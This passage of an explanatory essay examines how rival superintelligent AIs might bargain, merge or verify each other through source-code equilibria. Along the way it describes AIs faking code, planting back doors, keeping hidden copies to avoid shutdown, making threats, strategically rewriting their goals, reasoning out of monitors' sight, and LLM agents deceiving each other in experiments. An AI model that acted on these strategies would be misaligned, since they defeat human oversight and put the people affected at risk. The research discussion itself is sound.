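The merged utility function must then be a weighted sum of the original two, with positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. By the last condition, the merged AI's score for a plan depends only on how good the plan is for A and for B. A, B and the merged AI all maximise expected utility using the same odds, so each values a coin toss between two plans at the average of its values for the two. The merged AI's scores can average in this way only if they are a weighted sum of A's and B's scores, apart from the constant.

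*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a closely related result about Pareto-optimal plans. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one AI without being worse for the other. If the AIs can choose between plans by lottery, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, though one of the weights may be zero.

Here is an example with three plans. Plan 1 is worth 10 to A and 0 to B, plan 2 is worth 0 to A and 10 to B, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. The two weights add up to 1, and the table gives the merged AI's score for each plan:

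| A's weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | Compromise |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | Compromise |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | Plan 1 or compromise |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Plan 1 |

Raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 has no effect, but once it passes 0.7, B gets nothing. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose a deal. Each side has a fallback, the utility it expects if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the deal is Pareto-optimal, sides in identical positions get equal gains, changing the scale on which a side measures its utility does not change the deal, and neither does removing options the sides would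 not have chosen.

With a fallback of 0 for each AI, the compromise has a product of 7 × 7 = 49, while plans 1 and 2 both have a product of 0. A coin toss between plans 1 and 2 would give each AI an expected 5, for a product of 25. Because the coin toss scores 25 although both of its outcomes score 0, an AI cannot use the Nash product as its utility function and satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. But the AIs could use the Nash rule once to choose a deal, then give the merged AI weights that lead to it. At the Nash solution, each side's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so the weights are equal here because the gains are equal.

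Under this rule, a stronger AI gets a larger share because it expects more from war, the fallback if the two don't merge. In the dispute over how humanity should live, A expected 0.5 from war and B expected 0.3. If A's share is x, the product of their gains over war is (x − 0.5)(0.7 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6, the division Alexander's AIs wanted. A merged AI that maximised 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) would put everyone under A's method, and B would rather fight than merge on those terms.

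### When the AIs have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem needs a shared set of probabilities, which two separately built AIs may not have. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a Pareto-optimal merger looks like without shared probabilities. Its example is a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

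An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is a bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake. For the same reason, a robot with fixed weights could not offer them this deal. Critch proves that any fixed weights would leave at least one of them expecting less than 27.

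According to Critch's theorem, a Pareto-optimal robot must judge what is good for each owner by that owner's own beliefs, and must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to whatever the robot then observes. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and A had given an event a probability of 0.8 while B had given it 0.4. If the merged AI observes the event, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4, a ratio of 2 to 1. If it observes that the event did not happen, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, and the ratio is 1 to 3.

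With the three plans above, a ratio of 2 to 1 gives A a weight of 0.67, so the merged AI still chooses the compromise. A ratio of 1 to 3 gives B a weight of 0.75, so it chooses plan 2. Before the observation, A expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6, and B expects 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8. A would be better off with a fixed compromise, so it should ask for a larger starting weight before it agrees to merge. Critch points out that Pareto optimality alone doesn't guarantee either side a better deal than its fallback. A machine that served only one side would also be Pareto-optimal.

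If two AIs share a goal and disagree only about methods, the shifting weights are much less strange. In the dispute over the irreversible change to everyone's brain, A expected 8 from it, B expected 4, and both expected 6 from the safe method. With equal weights, the merged AI scores the irreversible method at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so it is indifferent, like a single AI with a credence of 0.6. If A then forecasts an unrelated experiment better than B does, and the weights become 2 to 1, the irreversible method scores 6.67 and the merged AI uses it.

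A merger can settle a dispute over methods by favoring the AI with the better forecasting record, even when the AIs have no more evidence to share. The result may not be good, since an AI's record on other forecasts may be a poor guide to how well it predicts the effects of permanent brain changes.

The "probability as caring" idea from the 2017 thread helps explain why the weights shift. Once B treats the difference between its credences and A's as a difference in values, there is only one set of probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again, and fixed weights on utility functions rewritten to include that difference lead to the same choices as Critch's shifting weights.

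When the AIs also disagree about what happiness is, the same rule gives an AI that is better at forecasting chemistry more say over whether people can refuse to have their brains altered. Both AIs accept this in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster, but the people whose brains could be altered have not agreed to it.

Critch assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If they haven't, he suggests one side might give up some of its weight in return for the other's information. He also warns that each side may have reason to exaggerate its fallback or misreport its beliefs.

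### Who sets the scales and weights

Multiplying an AI's utility function by ten doesn't change its choices, but it can change the choices of a merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of that function and another AI's. The brain-altering AI gave 100 to a world where every brain is altered, 60 to one where only those who ask have theirs altered, and 30 to one where no brain is altered. The choice-preserving AI gave the same worlds 0, 80 and 100. With equal weights, the totals are 100, 140 and 130, so the merged AI alters only the brains of those who ask. If the choice-preserving AI multiplies its scores by ten, the totals become 100, 860 and 1,030, and the merged AI alters nobody's brain.

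The obvious remedy is to rescale each AI's scores so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. The three worlds then total 1, 1.23 and 1, so the middle world wins again. But the result changes if the AIs also score a horrible world that nobody is proposing, to which the choice-preserving AI gives −900 and the brain-altering AI gives 30. Because the choice-preserving AI rates this world so far below the original three, its rescaled scores for those three become 0.9, 0.98 and 1. These are so close together that the other AI's preferences determine the outcome, and the merged AI alters every brain.

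Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, notes the same difficulty for human moral views, since there is no agreed way to compare the stakes under one theory with the stakes under another. The Nash rule avoids it, because multiplying one side's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option still wins. But the result then depends heavily on each side's fallback, which a threat can change.

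In the example with plans 1 and 2, suppose B threatens to override people's choices at random while leaving them just as content. A's utility from this would be −20, and B's would be −1 because it would waste a little effort. The highest product now comes from a lottery with about a 60% chance of plan 2 and a 40% chance of the compromise. A's expected utility falls from 7 to 2.8, B's rises to 8.8, and B's weight in the matching sum rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For this to work, A has to believe that B would carry out the threat, though B never has to do so.

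Threats to hurt people work less well when both AIs care about the harm. If carrying out the threat would be worth −20 to each AI, the compromise is still the Nash bargaining solution. A benevolent AI is most vulnerable to threats against something that it values and its rival does not.

Alexander suggested that a strong AI might give a weaker rival more weight than the balance of power requires, because it would have wanted the same treatment if it had turned out to be the weaker one. If A and B had been equally likely to end up with a weight of 0.8, a rule based on strength would have given each an expected 5 (an even chance of 10 or 0), while a rule of equal weights would have given each 7. A set of online notes on *The Hour I First Believed* argues that this is much trickier than Alexander makes it sound. An AI that already knows it is stronger can get 10 by insisting on its strength.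 To be generous for Alexander's reason, it has to care about how it would have fared in a situation that never arose and decide how likely that situation was.

### Rules that don't fit into a sum

Suppose A will not accept even the smallest chance of overriding someone's consent, no matter how much happiness would result. No finite penalty in a weighted sum can express this rule. If an override counts as −1,000 points, a large enough gain for B will outweigh it. If it counts as minus infinity, any weight for A above zero gives A a veto over every plan with the slightest risk of an override. Almost every plan has some such risk, so almost all plans would tie at minus infinity.

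Hibbard remarks that utility functions can include preferences that come from rules. This is true of simple rankings of a limited number of outcomes, but expected utility also requires a condition on lotteries. If an agent prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, it must find some lottery between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as the middling one. An AI with an absolute rule doesn't meet this condition, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it.

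The AIs could keep the rule outside the sum, so that the merged AI would first discard every plan that breaks the rule and then maximise the sum over the rest. In the example with the three worlds, this would leave the world where only those who ask have their brains altered and the world where nobody does. The brain-altering AI would get 60 from the first of these, more than the 45 it expected from war, so it could accept the merger. The merged AI would still need a limit on risk, such as ignoring any chance of an override that is below one in a million. But if it took a million separate actions that each had a one-in-a-million chance of an override, the chance of at least one override would be 63%.

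A rule about one's own conduct may not forbid helping others to do what it prohibits. Ord observes that someone might think it wrong to lie but not wrong to persuade somebody else to lie. A Kantian AI with such a rule could refuse to alter anyone's brain but still help to build a successor that would. Another Kantian AI might regard the successor's acts as its own.

### Changing goals to get a better merger

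An AI normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A paperclip maximiser would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that it may still switch if other agents can observe its goals and will treat it better afterwards. A merger is one example, since the paperclip maximiser may get more paperclips by caring about thumbtacks as well.

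An AI could also get better terms by changing its goals before the merger, which has much the same effect as committing itself to a demand. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an agent that has to split $100 with another agent makes itself hate getting less than $80.

In the merger example with equal weights, A could change itself so that plan 1 is worth 20 to it. The merged AI would then score plan 1 at 10 and the compromise at 7, and would choose plan 1. If B did the same for plan 2, the two plans would tie at 10, and a coin toss between them would be worth 5 to each AI by its original standards. Each AI does better by changing itself, whatever the other does, but both would get 7 if neither changed. Inspecting the AIs' goals would not prevent this, because A really would value plan 1 at 20. To prevent it, the AIs would have to base the merger on their original goals, and prove what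 those goals were.

Merging can also make a goal easier to lose. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a half-and-half goal. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because their merged goal values the extra thumbtacks more than the lost paperclips, and the AI that began by wanting paperclips ends up wanting to get rid of them.

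An AI that merges its goals with another's could protect itself by refusing any later change that is worse by its original standards. But its partner would then have less reason to trust the merger, because the AI's old goals would still control what it could become. An AI might also hide a program that restores its old goals later. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to spend resources searching for such programs, even in themselves, because an AI could have planted one and then erased its memory of doing so.

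### When compromise is cheap

The AIs might not need to merge if they can trade. Ord uses "moral trade" to mean trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to one that campaigns for gun control. They realise that their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Similarly, two AIs that each plan to spend a tenth of their resources on defences against the other could agree to spend those resources on curing diseases.

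Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its promise and wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If B promises to leave a million brains alone in return for some computing power, A has to judge whether B was ever going to alter them. B may even announce plans it doesn't care about so that A will offer it something to drop them. Ord adds that a strict duty to keep promises can make an agent a better trading partner, while under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal if it could do more good that way without being caught or losing its reputation. By that reasoning, a Kantian AI might be easier to trade with than one that maximises happiness.

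Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider trade on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine one group that wants a utopia by common-sense standards and another that wants as much total happiness as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets all the other galaxies within reach, each comes very close to its best possible future. Groups can also trade over time, because some care most about people alive now and others don't mind waiting. Or they can look for a "hybrid good", such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

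The compromise worth 7 to each AI could be a hybrid good. If the AIs would each get 5 from splitting their resources in half, the hybrid would give both of them 2 more. If the hybrid were worth only 4 to each, they would do better to split the resources.

Vast resources help most when an AI needs only a small part of them, or when it doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. If A thinks altering brains without consent is terribly wrong in any galaxy, B can't get A to agree by offering it the Milky Way. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also doubtful about gains from trade between views on which every extra unit of resources is equally valuable. Each view may imply a very specific best use for a galaxy, and a hybrid of the two uses could be nearly worthless on either view.

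They also warn of a "narcissism of small differences". Two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Benevolent AIs are in a similar position if they care about the same 8 billion people. A paperclip maximiser might leave the Earth alone in exchange for a few extra galaxies, but an AI that wants to make those particular people happy might not.

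Threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. Forethought's essay argues that even if threateners carry out only a few of their threats, the harm could outweigh most of what is good about the future, because some terrible things may take few resources to create or may matter more than good things of the same size. Suppose 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Even if the other 99% is spent well, the harm (1.00) slightly exceeds the good (0.99). An AI that refuses to make threats could also lose most of its resources to one that makes them, even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, but they are not sure that rival groups would agree to a legal system that prevents such threats, or that such a system would last.

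## Whether AIs could prove their goals by showing their source code

An AI should not trade or merge with another unless it has good reason to expect the other to go through with the deal. People can't inspect each other's reasoning, so they rely on contracts, reputations and facial expressions. Before acting, two AIs might be able to show each other the programs that will make their decisions.

The temptation to strike first shows what this could achieve. Suppose A and B have agreed on a 60–40 division of humanity, but each would do better by attacking before the other does. The table uses the same chances and losses as the earlier example, and assumes that A would win 60% of the time if both attacked at once:

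| | B holds its fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its fire** | 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B | 0.35 for A, 0.45 for B |
| **A attacks** | 0.65 for A, 0.15 for B | 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which holding fire is cooperating and attacking is defecting. The AIs play only once, so neither can punish the other later. Both therefore attack, even though both would do better if neither did.

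### Cooperating with an exact copy

Now suppose each AI leaves the decision to a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this situation in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). One program he considered compares the other's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects if they are not. If both AIs use it, neither attacks. If A switches to any program that isn't an exact copy, B's program attacks, and A gets at most 0.50 instead of 0.60. If B switches instead, A's program attacks, and B gets at most 0.30 instead of 0.40. Neither gains by switching alone, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

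*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. If two copies differ by even a single space, both attack. AIs from different companies would be unlikely to match line for line, and the paper compares a population of CliqueBots to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". The companies could list acceptable programs, but they would have to choose them in advance. Two AIs that could talk might instead agree on one short program and both use it to control their weapons, so that only that program would need to match.

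A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation contains another, and neither program finishes. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without simulating 1% of the time, so that the chain ends after about a hundred levels on average. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the main alternative, which uses mathematical proofs.

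### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, which in a war means attacking. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because a number can encode a program's text. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because if the opponent is going to attack, there is no proof that it will cooperate, and FairBot attacks too.

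Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and Barasz and colleagues note that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true"), it can also prove P. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because mathematicians generally believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, which would make the implication true for every P.

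Let F be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and G the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that both are true has five steps:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of F, and the first cooperates if there is a proof of G. Peano arithmetic can establish this from their code, so it proves □F → G and □G → F.
2. It follows that if F and G both have proofs, both are true.
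3. A proof of "F and G" yields a proof of each.
4. So Peano arithmetic can prove that if "F and G" has a proof, "F and G" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "F and G".

Since a proof exists, each FairBot eventually finds it and cooperates. Slepnev, who later took part in the 2017 thread, was the first to prove this result.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline how Löb's theorem avoids the apparent circularity. Logicians can construct a sentence that amounts to "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs cooperate." Suppose there is a proof of it. The programs can verify that proof and deduce from the sentence that both will cooperate. Once they have proved this, they cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That conclusion is the sentence itself, so this reasoning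 proves it, and both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need to share any code. Their makers can write them in different programming languages and even give them somewhat different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove a common core of statements. This makes FairBot much better suited than CliqueBot to AIs from different makers.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues see this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against programs that always cooperate. In the scenario from the table above, it would attack an AI that had shown it would never attack anyone. Transparency could therefore be dangerous for a benevolent AI that refused to fight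 under any circumstances.

### Reasoning with a limit

FairBot may search forever if there is no proof to find. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies defect if k is too small for any useful proof, but they cooperate if k is large enough.

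This surprises most people who work with computers. Critch and colleagues call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95% thought that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof, so the programs would defect.

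CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", seems nicer than DUPOC and never takes advantage of a program that cooperates with it. But two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other, because the self-fulfilling argument now leads to a proof of defection. Two AIs that each attack only if they have proof that the other will attack could therefore live in peace while their code is secret, but fight once they have shown it to each other. Critch and colleagues advise human institutions to replace CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones before revealing their inner workings.

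They conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must do opposite things. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. If one AI used DUPOC and another used CUPOD, the second, more trusting AI would hold its fire while the first attacked.

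Experts can easily make mistakes in this area. Levine reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also found that the 2022 paper wrongly predicted that a certain program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The program always defects if k is large enough.

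The theorem shows that some value of k is large enough, but nobody knows how large k must be for a realistic program. Trying every text of up to k characters would also take far too long. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter, so programs that tried the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Two AIs that both wanted peace could send each other the proof.

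### A deal without a shared goal

None of this creates the united utility function that Turchin and Denkenberger thought MIRI had in mind. If A and B both use FairBot, each has established only that the other will not attack on this occasion, and they still disagree about how people should live. The work Turchin and Denkenberger cite, by LaVictoire and colleagues, is apparently another version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions a workshop version of that paper, from the same year as the paper, with the authors listed in a different order.

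Slepnev proposed in the 2017 thread that AIs could merge by building a successor together. He was also the first to prove the FairBot result, which may be how the 2018 paper came to link the two ideas, though this is a guess.

Cooperation between programs might keep the peace even without a merger. In the example of B's upgrade, A attacked because B could not bind itself to leave A 60% of humanity. If B could give permanent control of its weapons to a program that kept this promise, and A could verify this, A would have no reason to attack. Neither AI would have to prove its goals, only what its weapons would do, which is a much smaller task than proving that an entire mind is benevolent.

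The AIs would still have to agree on a division. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but here, programs that attack if the other side breaks a deal could support any share for A between 50% and 70%. If the two programs require incompatible shares, reading each other's code will only show the AIs that they are about to fight.

### If the code can be faked

If the axioms are sound, not even a superintelligence can find a valid proof of a false statement. This rules out faking a mathematical proof, contrary to one commenter in the 2017 thread, who argued that an AI clever enough to prove that it always cooperates would also be clever enough to fake the proof. But A could still deceive B by giving it the code of a FairBot and then attacking with something else. B could validly prove that the FairBot would not attack, but the proof would not cover A's actual weapons.

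Suppose that each AI can always deceive the other by replacing its program with one that looks exactly the same to the other side but acts however the AI likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, leaving aside random choices, an outcome can then be an equilibrium only if it would have been one when neither program could see the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides attack. B's program can respond only to what it sees, so A can attack without changing B's response, and B can do the same to A.

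The theorem covers only perfect fakes. Suppose instead that each AI has a chance q of noticing the other's switch in time to attack as well. Switching secretly then gives A an expected 0.65(1 − q) + 0.50q, which is more than 0.60 only if q is less than one third. The same is true for B, so a one-in-three chance of discovery would deter both. But if A's surprise attack were certain to succeed and did no damage, it would be worth 1 to A, and B would need an 80% chance of noticing the switch to deter A.

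Duclaux and colleagues simulated something similar with eight small programs that had only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the information removed. When programs required 80% confidence that their opponent was one they would cooperate with, there was no cooperation at a transparency of 0.47 and full cooperation at 0.48. When they required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 or less was enough. When they required certainty, they needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the programs the researchers chose, and the game was always a prisoner's dilemma.

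A rival can prove its goals to an AI by showing its source code only if the AI can verify that the rival actually runs that code, predict what the code will do, and be confident that it won't change.

### Is this the code that runs?

Clifton and colleagues suggest AIs could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies for as long as they like. A reader asked how an AI would know the copy was true. One of the paper's authors replied that, as far as they knew, none of the research on programs that read each other's code explains this. The author thought advanced AIs might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate, but might also find unexpected ways to deceive each other.

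A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, could be part of the answer. If A publishes the hash of its code, B can check that the file on A's computer today is the one B inspected yesterday. But this doesn't show that the file controls A's weapons. Remote attestation goes further by having a chip hash the software it is running and sign the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.

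B would then have to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing key from Intel's SGX, a widely used security system of this kind. A superintelligence might find similar flaws, or run the factory that makes the chips. People usually deal with this problem by using a trusted third party, but two superintelligences may not be able to find one that neither could manipulate.

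Even genuine source code can be misleading. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler inserts the back door into other programs and into new versions of itself, so reading their source code doesn't reveal it.

The hardest thing for an AI to prove may be that it has no other copies. A could let B inspect every machine B knows about while keeping a second version of itself offline until a certain date. Attestation can show what one chip is running, but not that A has no other chips.

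### Can the other AI understand it?

FairBot's code is a few lines long, but a neural network can have trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can read its goals from them. Levine writes in September 2026 that even an AI's engineers often cannot understand its thinking except through its chain of thought, the text it produces while it reasons. Investigators relied on such text to find out what had happened after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes them very hard to monitor. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering the signals inside it, but he says this technique is often brittle and unreliable.

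Watching what an AI does is a poor substitute. Levine gives the example of an AI trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI seemed to be trying to reach the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, they found that it had learned to go right instead. B could test a copy of A in a million situations and still not know what A would do in the next one. B would learn even less if the copy could tell that it was being tested.

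Someone could also hide bad behaviour in a network deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a back door in a machine-learning model so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing would reveal it. For some simple kinds of network, even someone with access to all the weights could not find it.

Superintelligences would presumably be far better than people at reading neural networks, so human failures in 2026 are weak evidence about what they could do. But they would also be better at hiding things. An AI that wanted others to trust it could make itself easier to read. It would have a reason to do so when facing DUPOC, which cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. If a well-meaning AI's code were too tangled to verify, DUPOC would treat that AI the same way it treats an enemy.

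Current AIs already read short programs well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

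In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each copy could read its opponent's program from the previous round, and the programs could read each other's current code while they played. The researchers told some copies to get the highest score they could, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair wrote programs for ten rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times in each of two games.

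The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, though they and the pure score-maximisers exploited the cooperative ones somewhat. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied mainly on how earlier games had gone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid, the score-maximisers took over.

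Visible code did not eliminate deception in these experiments, even though the researchers guaranteed that the code was genuine. Opponents could see only a program that the model had written for the occasion, not the inside of the model itself. Superintelligences could use the same arrangement for their weapons, if each could be sure that only the visible program controlled its rival's weapons.

### Will it stay the same?

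B could pass every inspection and then rewrite itself. It might do this without intending to cheat, because an AI has to change its code to improve itself, and a small change could have unforeseen effects. The two AIs could agree to inspect every update, but this would slow both down, and each would have a reason to keep improving in secret.

An AI, B, could try to prove that all its future versions will keep a promise, but Löb's theorem makes this difficult. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Suppose that B will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well, and that the successor will act on whatever it proves. B then has to show that everything the successor proves is true. If the two use the same proof system, B must prove □P → P for every statement P, where □P means that the system proves P. By Löb's theorem, B can't do this unless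 the system is inconsistent. B could give each successor a weaker proof system, but it would eventually run out of systems strong enough to be useful. Otherwise it has to accept something less than proof.

People and companies also change, but they still make treaties and contracts because the other side can usually respond to a violation. Two AIs could rely on the same ability to respond if they improved slowly and neither could win with a single surprise attack.

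### Showing secrets only on agreed conditions

An AI that reveals its code may also reveal how to defeat it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries disputing territory. The first country offers to divide it, but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to check, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't attack on a guess. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer. A strong second country would rather fight than accept that offer or let the inspectors in.

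Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each side hand its decisions to a device that can read the other side's device. Each device reveals its side's secrets only if the other will do the same and carry out the agreed deal. The second country can then show that its army is strong, because it knows that the first country's device will not order a sneak attack. They prove that such devices can support any feasible deal that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if the other side punished it. The simplest devices recognise only specific counterparts, as CliqueBot does, but a version for computer programs uses simulation and works with a wider range of counterparts.

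All this assumes that nobody can disclose something false, so it removes an honest AI's reason for secrecy but doesn't solve the problem of fake code. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the abilities this approach requires. The AIs might do something similar by running their inspection programs on a sealed computer that reports only whether each AI has passed. Both would have to trust that computer, which they could build together.

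### Building a successor together

Slepnev's proposal in the 2017 thread doesn't require either AI to verify the other's existing code. It has four steps:

1. The AIs negotiate the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it at a site that both of them can watch.
3. They hand over all their resources to it, a little at a time.
4. They shut themselves down, and the joint AI pursues the goals they agreed on.

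Slepnev argued that neither AI would have to prove it was rational, because they could design the process so that if either departed from it, the other would benefit. The plan also makes the three questions about code easier to answer, because both AIs can watch the chips being made and the software being loaded, choose a design they both understand, and build in agreed limits on later changes.

The gradual transfer is meant to limit what either side could gain by cheating. Suppose A and B each hand over 1% of their resources at a time to a joint AI. If A stops halfway, B has given up at most one more instalment than A, and everything already transferred belongs to an AI that serves them both. Once the joint AI is stronger than either A or B, it could compel them to hand over the rest.

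The commenter who had worried about faked proofs objected that an AI could cheat at the last step by not shutting down. He said that, in his experience of business, almost every deal involved some cheating, always of a new kind. An AI that stayed on after giving away its resources would not be much of a threat unless it had kept some that its rival didn't know about. B can watch the building site but may not be able to watch the whole planet. A hidden copy of A would still face the much stronger joint AI, so it would probably need a back door into it.

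If A is better at designing AIs than B, it could propose a design for the merged AI that looks fair to B but contains a flaw only A can see. B could insist on a simpler design, but a simple AI might lose to a rival that hadn't joined the merger.

Another commenter thought that the AIs would have to create the merged superintelligence before they could start bargaining over it. Neither would reveal its secret advantages unless a neutral judge controlled enough resources to stop the other from exploiting them.

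## Why several superintelligences are harder to predict than one

If two superintelligences can't predict each other with certainty, people watching them are unlikely to do better. Turchin and Denkenberger write that the interactions of several superintelligences are harder to predict than the behavior of one, but they give no argument for this.

### What a goal reveals about one AI

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A player weaker than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But the weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a mind much greater than ours, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone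 else could write it.

Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your predictions for each player's next move are therefore the same, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the stronger a chess program is, the surer we are of the result and the less sure we are of its next move.

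The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence with a known goal. If the brain-altering AI were the only superintelligence, nobody could say what technology it would use, but we could reasonably expect it to alter every brain eventually. That prediction depends on knowing its goal more precisely than the phrase "human happiness" describes it.

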